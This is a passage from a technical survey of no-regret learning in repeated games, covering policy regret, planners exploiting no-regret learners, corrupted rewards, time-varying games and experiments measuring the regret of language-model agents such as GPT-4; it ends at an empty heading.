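When both players have vanishing policy regret, their average play approaches the set of policy equilibria, as Arora and colleagues call them. Suppose each player remembers one round. Each player then chooses a rule that sets their next action based on the other player's last action. A distribution over pairs of rules turns play into a Markov chain, a random process in which the next pair of actions depends only on the current pair. The distribution is a policy equilibrium if the chain has a long-run pattern of play from which neither player would gain by switching to one fixed action, given how the other player's rule would respond to the switch.

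For example, two tit-for-tat players who start out cooperating will keep cooperating, and a player who switched to constant defection would soon earn 0.2 instead of 0.6. Mutual cooperation is therefore a policy equilibrium, but it is not a CCE. Arora and colleagues prove that every CCE of a two-player game is also the long-run play of some policy equilibrium, so the CCE are a strict subset of the long-run plays of policy equilibria.

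Mutual defection is thus still possible. Vanishing policy regret allows cooperation but does not guarantee it, and the prediction is weaker because the set of equilibria is larger. Arora and colleagues leave open whether the welfare guarantees for smooth games extend to this larger set, and how to define reactions among three or more players.

### Repeated policy regret

Policy regret compares the agent only with fixed actions, but a good strategy against a responsive opponent may itself respond to past play. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the agent with strategies that depend on the history and change over time. Repeated policy regret is the most that the agent could have gained by using such a strategy if the opponents had kept their own strategies and responded to the new history. For two tit-for-tat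 players, it is 0.2 in total, however long the game, because a player gains from defecting only in the last round.

Without further limits, repeated policy regret must grow linearly with T in the worst case. Liu and colleagues identify three limits that are necessary.

- **The comparison strategy must change slowly.** Suppose the agent guesses which side of a coin is up, and the opponent always shows the side that the agent is less likely to guess. The agent is wrong at least half of the time, while a strategy free to change every round could have been right every time.
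- **The comparison strategy must not have perfect memory.** A strategy that never changes can still count the rounds so far and prescribe a separate guess for each.
- **The opponent must not have perfect memory.** An opponent could let the agent's first action decide the rest of the game.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the last case. Suppose the opponent either copies the agent's first action or does the opposite, then repeats that choice forever, and the agent doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces. If the agent cooperates first with probability q, it loses at least 0.4 − 0.6q per round against the copying opponent, compared with always cooperating. Against the other opponent it loses at least 0.6q per round, compared with always defecting. For any q, at least one of these losses is 0.2 or more. In Liu and colleagues' version, the opponent needs to remember only the previous round,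 because its own last action already reflects the agent's first one.

Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the opponent's memory fades. Once the recent history is fixed, older events may change the probability of an action only by a factor that approaches 1 exponentially fast as that recent history gets longer. They give three algorithms, one of which relies on solving a non-convex optimisation problem, which may be impractical.

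Another considers changing the strategy in only one round at a time, which makes the problem convex, and uses gradient descent to improve the strategy. Its guarantee requires opponents to react very weakly to past play. In a two-player game, the probability of an action after one history must be at least seven eighths of its probability after any other. The opponent's probability of cooperating can then vary by at most 1/15. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent would gain at most 0.6/15 = 0.04 in the next round by cooperating but lose 0.2 in the current one, so the guarantee does not cover opponents who make cooperation worthwhile.

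The remaining algorithm covers opponents who respond to the agent's past play. It treats the last M rounds as the state of a Markov game and works with the long-run frequency of each combination of state and joint action, because expected reward is linear in these frequencies. All players must play with some randomness, and the opponents must change their strategies slowly. A tit-for-tat player who makes occasional mistakes meets both conditions. If the total change in strategies stays bounded, reducing regret per round to ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, or 10,000 for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

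Both this algorithm and gradient descent need to know how the opponents would have responded to each possible history, but an agent with bandit feedback observes only the rewards of the actions it played.

If all players achieve low repeated policy regret over some number of rounds and then cycle through the same strategies forever, their strategies also form an approximate subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. No player can gain much from a slowly changing deviation after any history, including histories that these strategies would never produce.

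Liu and colleagues tested the gradient method on a stag hunt in which two hunters earn 1 each if both choose stag and 0.5 each if both choose hare. If their choices differ, the stag hunter earns 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. In a single round, stag is better only if the other hunter chooses it with probability above 2/3. Across 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, with memories of one to three rounds, the method led the players to the better equilibrium more often. Both equilibria also exist in the one-shot game, so the experiment tests which one the players reach and does not test tit-for-tat cooperation.

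### Markov games

When a game has several steps and states, even an opponent with a short memory can be hard to learn against. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies opponents who respond to the agent's whole policy, meaning its plan for every state and step. If the opponent can change its response rule between episodes, the number of episodes the agent needs can grow exponentially with the length of the game, even when the opponent ignores the agent's play.

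A fixed response rule helps, but the opponent might still respond favourably to a single policy and badly to all others, so the agent may have to try them one by one. With two actions, five states and five steps, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, deterministic policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also require the opponent to respond similarly to similar policies. The agent can then achieve policy regret of order √T. If the opponent reacts only to the current policy, the other factors in the bound are polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

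Their agent observes the state and the opponent's actions. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains the same order of regret when the agent sees only its own partial observations. The agent keeps one policy for a whole block of episodes, so that the opponent's memory contains only that policy, and ends the block early if the data contradict its model. The opponent's response rule must be fixed and smooth, and the observations must reveal enough about the hidden state. Under these conditions, the agent does not need to see its opponents' strategies, which Liu and colleagues' methods require. Arora also proves a lower bound of order √T and extends the method to opponents whose memory fades geometrically.

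### An opponent who plans

An opponent may know that the agent runs a no-regret algorithm and plan its play accordingly, instead of running a learning algorithm itself. The agent's guarantee still holds, since it applies against any opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agent's average reward cannot fall below 0.2 by more than its regret per round. But joint play need not approach a CCE, because the guarantee covers only the agent's regret and the opponent's may be large.

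In the following game, the first number is the planner's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Planner plays top | 0.4, 1 | 0.8, 0 |
| Planner plays bottom | 0.2, 0 | 0.6, 1 |

Top always gives the planner 0.2 more than bottom, so two no-regret learners would settle on top and left, where the planner earns 0.4 and the learner 1. If the planner instead plays bottom in a random 55% of rounds, right is better for the learner by 0.1. Over a million rounds, an Exp3 learner then plays left at most 16,650 times on average, and the planner earns at least 0.683 per round. The learner has almost no regret, but its reward falls from 1 to about 0.55. The planner's external regret is 0.11 per round, so the CCE gap is 0.11.

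The planner's benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by publicly committing to a mixed strategy if the learner then best responded and broke ties in the planner's favour. In the example, this value is 0.7, which the planner earns by committing to play top and bottom equally often. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a planner can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no weakly dominated actions. As in the example, the planner shifts the committed strategy slightly so that the desired response is strictly best, and the learner's regret bound then limits how often the learner plays anything else.

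### Earning more than the value of commitment

The planner can earn much more against some learners. Exp3 and exponential weights are mean-based, which means they mostly play whichever action has the highest total reward so far. Deng and colleagues exploit this in the game below, where e is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner plays top | 0, e | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
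| Planner plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The planner can get a positive payoff only when the learner plays right, and the average payoff from right is positive only if the planner plays bottom more than half of the time. But then the learner's best response is middle, and the planner loses 2.

The planner can avoid this by playing top for the first half of the game and bottom for the second. During the first half, left builds up a small positive total for the learner, right stays at 0 and middle falls to −T/2. After the switch, left soon drops below 0. Middle now earns 1 per round but takes the whole second half to get back to 0. The learner therefore plays right for almost all of that half, and the planner earns 2 per round from this, or about 1 per round averaged over the whole game.

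The learner has almost no external regret, because no fixed action would have earned more than about 0. But middle would have earned 1 in nearly every round in which the learner played right, so its swap regret is about T/2.

Mark Braverman and colleagues found the same weakness in auctions in 2018. A seller facing a mean-based buyer can extract revenue close to the entire value that the trades create, as Collina, Fullerton and colleagues recount in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026). For general games, Deng and colleagues reduce finding the planner's best fixed schedule of play to steering the learner's running total for each action, but they leave open how to solve this problem.

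### Why low swap regret limits the planner

Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner has vanishing swap regret, the planner can beat the Stackelberg value by at most a vanishing amount per round. Consider all rounds in which the learner played some action b, and let α be the planner's average strategy in those rounds. If b were clearly not a best response to α, the learner would have done better by replacing it in all those rounds, and so would have swap regret. So b must be a best response to α, or the learner must have played it rarely. If b is a best response, the planner's average payoff in those rounds is at most the Stackelberg value, which is defined as the highest payoff the planner can get from any strategy when the learner best responds to it. The same argument applies to each of the learner's actions, so the bound holds for the whole game.

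Low external regret requires only that the learner do well against the planner's average over all rounds. In the three-action game, that average is half top and half bottom. Right is a best response to this average, but not to what the planner did while the learner was playing right.

With only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret. Besides the constant rules and the rule that changes nothing, the only swap rule exchanges the two actions, and its gain is the sum of the gains from the two constant rules. This is why no planner can earn more than 0.7 in the two-action game. The limit also holds in constant-sum games, where the planner can gain only what the learner loses.

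Low swap regret is also necessary to guarantee that a planner can't substantially beat the Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any algorithm without it, there is some game in which a planner can exceed that value by an amount proportional to T. According to *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026), later work also shows that mean-based algorithms are Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other algorithm never does worse and sometimes does better. The 2026 paper itself shows that in first-price auctions, simpler algorithms than those with low swap regret can be made equally safe.

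The protection may take effect slowly. Hartline gives an example in which the planner's payoff approaches the Stackelberg value very slowly as swap regret goes to zero. Hartline also notes that games with private information or successive moves require stronger conditions than low swap regret.

### Several learners and one planner

With more than one learner, neither half of this result holds in its original form. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the planner earns less than the Stackelberg value. The planner can still guarantee a version of that value that allows the learners' responses to be correlated.

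Low swap regret also no longer prevents manipulation. In an example by Collina and colleagues, two learners each want to match the planner's action, 0 or 1, while the planner wants them to differ from each other. Both learners run Blum and Mansour's construction. If the planner alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to 50–50, and their independent draws differ about half the time. If the planner tosses a coin each round instead, chance imbalances push both learners towards the same action, and they differ less often. The planner therefore gains by adapting its play over time. The proven advantage is only about 0.00001 per round, although a rough calculation for a fair coin gives about 0.016.

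Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that do prevent such gains when all learners use them together. In each round, the learners compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among themselves. They prove that no efficient method exists unless Nash equilibria are easy to compute. The learners must also know one another's payoff functions, so the algorithms cannot be used by agents whose rewards come from a model they cannot inspect.

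### Opponents who also influence the reward

A planner who can also alter the learner's observed rewards can exceed the Stackelberg value even when the learner has only two actions. In the two-action game, suppose the planner plays top in 90% of rounds and makes the learner observe 0 whenever it plays left. Left truly earns 0.9 on average and right earns 0.1, but the learner observes rewards that make right look better by 0.1. Over a million rounds, Exp3 plays left at most 16,650 times on average. The planner earns at least 0.773 per round, above the Stackelberg value of 0.7, and the learner loses about 0.8 per round compared with always playing left. The changes to the rewards total about 15,000, or 0.015 per round, and the per-round change shrinks to zero as T grows.

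Di and Gu's external-regret guarantee covers both kinds of influence, so a learner keeps its one-sided guarantee in the true game if the corruption budget is known and grows slowly. With two actions, this also restores the planner's limit in the long run.

With more actions, the learner needs low true swap regret. Low observed swap regret is enough if C, under the all-action count, grows more slowly than T. None of the works cited here gives such a guarantee under bandit feedback against a strong adversary.

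None of the policy-regret results cited here allow for corrupted rewards. Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume for simplicity that the agent knows the reward function, and in Arora's model the reward is a fixed function of the agent's observations. But if the reward model's error is at most ε in every round, whatever the agent plays, then true policy regret exceeds observed policy regret by at most 2εT over T rounds. The factor of 2 arises because the model can be off by up to ε per round on both the agent's actual play and the alternative it is compared with.

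The errors that the adversary would introduce if the agent played the alternative can matter even if they never occur. Suppose the other player in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates, and an adversary subtracts 0.6 from the agent's reward in the round after each defection. An agent that sees only its rewards cannot distinguish this player from one who plays tit-for-tat. If the agent has vanishing policy regret in its observed rewards, it learns to cooperate almost always, so the adversary changes almost none of its rewards. The agent's true policy regret still approaches 0.2 per round, because always defecting would have earned 0.8 per round instead of 0.6.

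## Payoffs and opponents that change over time

The opponents in the last section changed their play in response to the agent. The folk theorem allows this, but it assumes fixed payoffs and a fixed set of players. If the payoffs change, an average over rounds mixes several games. If new players replace old ones, the new players may have different payoffs and have not learned anything yet. An agent can then have no regret over a whole run and still choose the wrong action in half of the rounds.

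### A change halfway through the run

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma for 500,000 rounds. The payoffs then change to those of the earlier game in which cooperation earns 0.1 more than defection, and the agents play another 500,000 rounds. In the second half, an agent earns 0.75 or 0.15 for cooperating and 0.65 or 0.05 for defecting, depending on what the other agent does.

Let v be the share of first-half rounds in which an agent wrongly cooperates, and w the share of second-half rounds in which it wrongly defects. Compared with constant defection, each wrong cooperation costs the agent 0.2, and each cooperation in the second half gains it 0.1. The agent therefore has no external regret over the whole run if

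2v + w ≤ 1.

An agent that defects in all million rounds meets this condition, although defecting is wrong throughout the second half. An agent that cooperates in half of the first 500,000 rounds and all of the last 500,000 also meets it.

Exponential weights with full information ends up close to constant defection. Halfway through, defection leads by 100,000 in total reward, and cooperation makes up only 50,000 of this by the end, so both agents keep defecting. In the second half they earn 0.05 per round, whereas the only CCE would give them 0.75.

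Agents who switch at the right moment do better, but their average play over the whole run is not a CCE of either game. It is half mutual defection and half mutual cooperation, which leaves a CCE gap of 0.1 in the first game and 0.05 in the second. It is not a CCE of the game with averaged payoffs either, where defection leads by 0.05 and the gap is 0.025. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example with payoffs between −1 and 1. Both players choose an equilibrium of the current game in every round, yet their total payoff differs by T/2 from the equilibrium value of the summed game.

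*Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* illustrates the problem by simulating two sellers who run Exp3 and choose between prices of 1 and 2. Customers become more sensitive to price halfway through the season, so the high price is dominant in the first half and the low price in the second. Averaged over 750 simulations, joint play approached the high price in the first half but did not converge to the low price in the second.

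The demand formula in the example shows why regret is a weak guide here. Against a rival who charges the high price, matching it earns 0.30 more per potential customer in the first half and only 0.014 less in the second, so a seller could keep the high price all season without regret. If both sellers did this, their play in the second half would be as far as possible from the new equilibrium, although neither could gain more than 0.014 by deviating. They would each earn 0.77 instead of the equilibrium's 0.47.

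### Low regret on every interval

One remedy is to require low regret on every interval of rounds. For an interval I, let

Rᵢ(I) = max over b of Σₜ ᵢₙ ᴵ [ uᵢ(b, oₜ) − uᵢ(aₜ, oₜ) ].

If the payoffs stay the same throughout I, the identity behind the folk theorem applies to that interval alone:

CCE gap of average play over I = maxᵢ Rᵢ(I)/|I|,

or zero if every regret is negative. The agents do not need to know when the stable stretch begins or ends.

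AdaNormalHedge, a full-information algorithm by Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire, has this property. *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) gives an upper bound of 2√(L ln(Kt)) on its expected regret over an interval of L rounds ending at round t, where K is the number of actions. In the two-phase game, this bound is about 5,260 for the first half and 5,390 for the second. On average, an agent therefore chooses the wrong action in at most 5.3% of the first-half rounds and 10.8% of the second-half rounds.

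*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) shows how to build such an algorithm from any ordinary no-regret learner. The method starts a fresh copy of the learner on each of a set of intervals whose lengths are powers of two, so only about log₂ t copies are active in round t. In each round, it follows one copy at random, with more weight on copies that have done well. A copy that started after a change is unaffected by the old payoffs and soon gains weight. Any other interval splits into intervals from this set, with lengths that shrink by at least half towards both ends, so the total regret over an interval of length L stays of order √L, up to logarithms. However, the constants are large. With two actions, the explicit bound is vacuous for intervals that end at round one million and are shorter than about 660,000 rounds.

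### A comparator that switches actions

Another remedy is to measure switching regret, which compares the agent over the whole run with a sequence of actions that may switch up to S times. If regret on every interval of L rounds is at most c√L, then switching regret is at most c√((S + 1)T), because the sequence divides the run into at most S + 1 intervals with one action each.

The reverse does not hold. If a player has a regret of −0.1 per round in one stretch and 0.1 per round in a second stretch of the same length, its switching regret can be zero while the CCE gap in the second stretch is at least 0.1. This cannot happen if every game gives the player a dominant action, because regret within a stretch is then never negative.

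*Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency* uses a tracking error, computed by multiplying the length of each stretch of stable payoffs by the distance between average play in that stretch and the set of CCE, then summing over all stretches. This error grows more slowly than T if the number of payoff changes does, the comparator may switch at least that often, and the learners meet some mild extra conditions. Exp3.S, a version of Exp3 that keeps every action's weight from falling too low, meets these extra conditions with bandit feedback, as does any no-regret learner restarted at suitable intervals. If a player's comparator may switch less often than its payoffs change, some sequences of games make the tracking error grow in proportion to T, even if everyone else always plays a dominant action.

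*Equilibria in Repeated Games under No-Regret with Dynamic Benchmarks* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2022) proves that in a fixed game, the stricter benchmark, which permits a few switches between actions, still allows every CCE. In the proof, the players cycle through joint actions in the desired proportions and return to ordinary learning if anyone deviates. Because the cycle is short, a player could gain almost nothing from a few well-timed switches.

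The comparator's number of switches must be limited. With unlimited switches, it could choose the best response in every round, and players who matched it would be playing close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) uses this to show that no efficient algorithm can match such a comparator in general games, under the standard assumption that Nash equilibria are hard to compute.

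### What bandit feedback rules out

A learner that sees only its own reward cannot have low regret on every interval. Daniely and colleagues prove this with two actions, one with a constant loss of 0.5 and the other with a constant loss of 1. A learner with regret of at most k tries the worse action at most 2k times on average. If we divide the run into 4k equal intervals, then in at least one of them the learner has at least a 1/2 chance of never trying that action. If the action's loss had dropped to 0 during that interval, the learner would have had at least a 1/2 chance of missing the change, so its expected regret there would have been at least a quarter of the interval's length.

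For Exp3 with a regret bound of 1,665 over a million rounds, such an interval lasts about 150 rounds. A learner could notice shorter changes by trying the apparently worse action more often, but this would raise its regret when nothing changes. Daniely and colleagues conclude that, for any ε above 0, no bandit algorithm can guarantee regret of order L^(1−ε), up to logarithmic factors, on every interval of L rounds.

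The obstacle disappears if the agent can learn the reward of one more action per round. *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) achieves regret of order √(KL), up to logarithmic factors, on every interval with two queries per round. An agent could use this method if its reward model could also score an action it did not take.

Low switching regret is still possible with one reward per round. Exp3.S achieves regret of order √((S + 1)KT), up to logarithms, if its designer knows S. For S = 9, two actions and a million rounds, this is about 4,500, ignoring constants and logarithms. When S is unknown, Teodor Marinov and Julian Zimmert proved in 2021 that no algorithm can achieve the optimal rate for every S against an adaptive adversary. *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) shows that one algorithm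 achieves this rate for every S if the adversary fixes all losses in advance.

The new algorithm starts with a slow version of Exp3.S and reserves about half of the rounds for tests, in which small learners on intervals of many lengths try shifting probability towards single actions. The algorithm estimates how much these shifts reduce the loss. When the total reduction passes a threshold, it restarts the main learner at twice the speed, without having to locate or count the changes.

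Zhang's guarantee does not hold in games, because the other players' actions depend on what the learner did earlier. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) describes an adversary that exploits this dependence. The adversary improves a bad action while the learner is unlikely to try it, then makes it bad again as soon as the learner does. A learner that checks the action often therefore loses reward and gains almost nothing, but one that rarely checks can miss a long improvement.

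### How much change is too much

For two-player zero-sum games, Zhang and colleagues measure change in three ways. V is the sum of the squares of the largest payoff change from each round to the next, P is the total distance that the Nash equilibria move, and W is the total distance of the payoff tables from their average. Let Q be V plus the smaller of P and W.

Their algorithm combines learners of different speeds with others that always play one fixed action. Each player sees the expected reward of every action. If both players use the algorithm, each has regret of order √(1 + Q), up to logarithms, and never more than order √T. The total the two players could gain by best responding in each round is at most order T^(3/4) · (1 + Q)^(1/4). In the paper's two-phase example, V is 4 and P is 1, so Q is 5 however long the run.

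Anagnostides and colleagues obtain a faster rate for zero-sum games with optimistic gradient descent, in which each player moves its strategy in the direction of higher reward. The squared equilibrium gaps, summed over all rounds, are of order 1 + V′, where V′ combines changes in the payoffs with movements of approximate equilibria. V′ uses approximate equilibria because a tiny change in payoffs can make the exact equilibrium move far. In one sequence of games, the exact equilibria move by at least T/2 in total, while the measure based on approximate equilibria can be arbitrarily small.

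For general games, the theorem of Anagnostides and colleagues requires a mediator, an additional learner that proposes a distribution over joint actions while the players look for profitable deviations from it. The squared correlated-equilibrium gaps of the mediator's proposals then have a similar bound. Since every correlated equilibrium is a CCE, the proposals also approach the changing sets of CCE. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that no such result is possible without the mediator. Their players again need full feedback.

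*A Black-box Approach for Non-stationary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) covers general games with bandit feedback. If the game changes L times over T rounds, the sum of each round's CCE gap, measured in that round's game, is at most of order L^(1/4) · T^(3/4), even if the players don't know L. If the game instead drifts by a total of Δ, the bound is of order Δ^(1/4) · T^(3/4) when the players know Δ and Δ^(1/5) · T^(4/5) when they don't.

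Checking for change can cause larger losses in a game than for a single learner. To find out whether an action that was worse by D has become the best, a single learner needs about 1/D² trials and loses D in each, or about 1/D in total. In a game, each trial moves the players to a different joint action, from which another player might gain up to 1 by deviating. Over all the trials, these missed gains can add up to about 1/D². For D = 0.1, that is 100, compared with 10 for the single learner.

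The table converts these results into average gaps per round. The last column sets each measure of change to 100 over a million rounds and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Result | Feedback | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum games (Zhang and colleagues) | Full | ((1 + Q)/T)^(1/4) | 0.10 |
| Zero-sum games (Anagnostides and colleagues) | Full | √((1 + V′)/T) | 0.01 |
| General games with a mediator (Anagnostides and colleagues) | Full | √((1 + V′)/T) | 0.01 |
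| General games (Jiang and colleagues) | Bandit | (L/T)^(1/4) | 0.10 |

A hundred small changes may barely increase V′ but still count as L = 100, so the measures are not interchangeable. Jiang and colleagues also assume that all players follow their method, and leave open how to protect a player whose opponents do not follow it.

*Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (2026) weights past equilibrium gaps by factors that shrink exponentially with age, so good play long ago cannot make up for bad play now. It gives conditions under which this weighted regret goes to zero, meaning the players keep up with the moving equilibrium. One of its three algorithms needs only payoff values, not their gradients.

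### Players who leave

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, each of n players leaves after each round with probability p, and a new player with arbitrary payoffs takes the vacant place. A player stays for 1/p rounds on average, but the game stays the same for only about 1/(np) rounds. With many players, these periods are too short for average play to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the paper bounds total welfare instead.

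Its argument extends the one for smooth games. Take a near-optimal assignment of actions for each round, and suppose that a player's own part of it, or the player in that place, changes k times on average during the run. Low regret on every interval ensures that players do nearly as well as if they had followed their parts. For K actions and costs between 0 and 1, the average shortfall per player and round is at most

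2√((k + 1) ln(KT)/T).

Suppose 1,000 drivers choose among ten routes in each of a million rounds, in a congestion game with linear costs. Each driver leaves and is replaced with probability 1/100,000 per round, so there are about 10,000 replacements in total, or ten for each driver's place. The game therefore stays the same for about 100 rounds at a time. If the drivers restarted exponential weights after every replacement, Hartline's bound on each driver's regret would be 0.30 per round.

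Suppose some near-optimal assignment changes each driver's route only ten times, in addition to the ten replacements. Then k is 20, and the shortfall is at most 0.037. The smoothness argument multiplies this shortfall by 1.5, so the average cost per driver is at most 2.5 times that of the assignment, plus 0.055. But if each replacement changed everyone's route, k would be about 10,000 and the shortfall could reach 0.80.

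The result therefore depends on near-optimal assignments that rarely change. Lykouris and colleagues construct some with greedy algorithms that keep existing assignments when they can, and others with differentially private algorithms, which limit how much one person's data can affect what everyone else receives. For large congestion games with linear costs, they obtain a cost close to 2.5 times the optimum even if a share of 1/polylog(n) of the n players changes in each round, where polylog(n) is a power of log n. If players instead restarted their learning after announced changes, that share could be only of order ε²/n for a loss of ε.

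In auctions where each bidder wants one item, the allowed turnover does not depend on the number of bidders, but the theorem's constants make it very small. Suppose values lie between 0.5 and 1, each bidder has 200 possible bids, and the auction runs for 100 million rounds. To guarantee 19% of the optimal welfare (ε = 0.1), the theorem requires the turnover probability p to be at most about 0.00000003 per round, which means each bidder would stay for 32 million rounds on average.

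AdaNormalHedge needs full information, so these bounds do not directly cover agents that see only their own reward. But the proof adds up regret over the periods between changes in a player's benchmark, which suggests that low switching regret would be enough. Exp3.S could then replace AdaNormalHedge if the designer knew roughly how often the benchmark changes.

### Updating a reward model

When developers replace an agent's reward model with a retrained version, they change the observed game. While the version in use has errors of at most e, the true CCE gap is still at most the observed gap plus 2e.

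Suppose a reward model makes cooperation appear 0.1 better than defection in the prisoner's dilemma for 500,000 rounds, and the developers then correct it. With exponential weights and full information, cooperation has by then built up a lead of 50,000 in cumulative reward. After the correction, defection gains 0.2 on cooperation per round, so the agents take another 250,000 rounds to switch to defection. If they restart the algorithm at the correction, they cooperate in at most about 5,900 of the next 500,000 rounds on average, and Exp3 has the same bound.

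Developers know when they update a reward model, so they can tell the agents when to restart, or they can set the number of switches for Exp3.S. If the agents restart, each version must stay in use long enough for them to learn. With two actions, Exp3's regret bound falls to 0.01 per round after about 27,700 rounds, so reaching that level with every version allows 35 updates in a million rounds. If developers retrain the reward model on the agents' recent behaviour, the new payoffs also depend on past play, and guarantees that assume payoffs fixed in advance, such as Zhang's, no longer apply.

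### When an attack counts as a changing game

A game with payoffs changed by an adversary is also a time-varying game if the adversary sets the whole payoff table before the agents draw their actions. The table may depend on everything that happened earlier. Zhang and colleagues explicitly allow an adversary who knows the players' algorithms and past decisions.

A strong adversary acts after the agent draws its action. In the earlier attack on Exp3, the agent faces a fixed game if we write down what the adversary would do for each action. If we record only the changes the adversary actually makes, the payoff table for each round depends on the action the agent drew in that round. Such a table does not describe a game, so the guarantees for time-varying games do not apply.

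Even when the changes do form a game, adapting to them helps only if the altered rewards are the ones that count, which Tsuchiya and colleagues call Setting II. Suppose two agents have played the prisoner's dilemma for 500,000 rounds, and cooperation then appears 0.1 better than defection for 20,000 rounds. An agent running exponential weights barely reacts, because defection's lead in total reward falls only from 100,000 to 98,000. An agent running AdaNormalHedge cooperates in at least 9,400 of those 20,000 rounds on average.

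If the payoffs really changed, AdaNormalHedge correctly adapts, while exponential weights loses 0.1 in almost every one of the 20,000 rounds, about 2,000 in total. If the reward model was temporarily wrong, exponential weights loses almost nothing and AdaNormalHedge loses at least 1,880. The observed rewards can be identical in both cases, so the agent needs outside information to decide whether to adapt.

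## Language-model agents in repeated games

The guarantees so far apply to agents that run an algorithm with a proven regret bound. Many AI agents are instead language models that read a record of past rounds and write their next move. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds that few papers in this area prove strong regret bounds, particularly for adversarial or changing rewards. Whether such agents are no-regret learners must therefore be tested largely by experiment.

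### Measuring regret through text

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave language models full information. In each round, the prompt listed the losses of every action in all earlier rounds, and the model replied with a probability for each action. The prompt included an instruction to use this history, but did not explain how or mention regret. In repeated games, each model received only the payoffs its own actions would have earned against the others' mixed strategies, not the payoff table.

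The single-agent tests used two actions with losses between 0 and 10. Some losses came from uniform or normal distributions, and others followed a linear trend or a sine wave. The games included six standard two-player games, one of them a prisoner's dilemma, and 100 random ones with three or four players.

Vanishing regret is a property of the limit, but every experiment stops after finitely many rounds. Park and colleagues therefore used two statistical tests. The first counts how often average regret Rₜ/t falls from one round to the next. If it falls in s of T − 1 steps, the p-value is the probability of getting at least s heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The second test fits the line

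log Rₜ = β log t + constant,

where a slope β below 1 suggests that regret grows more slowly than t.

Both tests can give a favourable result for an agent whose average regret does not approach zero. If regret after t rounds is √t + 0.3t, for example, average regret falls in every round and the fitted slope over 500 rounds is about 0.85, but the average never drops below 0.3. A no-regret guarantee must also hold for every sequence of losses, so experiments on a sample of sequences can cast doubt on it but cannot establish it. Park and colleagues say they did not aim to determine whether any particular model is a no-regret learner.

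### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Park and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7b and Llama-3-70B, which are now several generations old. In most sequences and games, regret appeared to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, although GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two open models did worse. In most games, the language models often had lower regret than two standard no-regret algorithms.

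These algorithms were follow-the-regularized-leader and follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to each action's total loss and picks the action with the lowest result. In 500-round runs, GPT-4o saw only each action's total loss instead of the full history.

| Losses | GPT-4o | Regularized leader | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Normal | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
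| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sine wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o's slopes for random losses are consistent with vanishing regret, but they are weak evidence for it because they are close to the slope of the agent above that has a permanent regret of 0.3 per round.

GPT-4 easily predicted losses that alternated in a regular pattern, but it failed on two other simple sequences. In one, the two actions alternated as the bad choice. The bad action had a random loss between 9 and 10, and the good action had a loss that shrank like 25/t. An agent that always picks the action with the lower total loss so far picks the bad one in almost every round, so it eventually loses about 9.5 per round. Playing the same action every round, whichever it is, loses about half as much.

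In the other sequence, an adversary assigned a loss of 10 to the action to which the model gave the higher probability and 0 to the other. The better fixed action loses at most 5 per round on average. An agent that puts 70% on the more likely action each round loses 7 per round, so its regret is at least 2 per round. Only an agent that stays close to 50–50 can have regret per round that approaches zero. In 20 runs on each sequence, neither test could rule out that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to t.

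Park and colleagues offer a possible explanation for both the successes and the failures. In the quantal-response model of human choice, people pick the action whose loss is lowest after random error is added. If a language model's training text pairs noisy observations of losses with good choices, then under further assumptions a model that predicts the text perfectly will choose like follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm with vanishing regret. With the size of the error fitted to GPT-4's choices, the quantal-response model predicted GPT-4's regret well on the ordinary sequences but not on the two where GPT-4 failed to behave like a no-regret learner.

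### Training on regret

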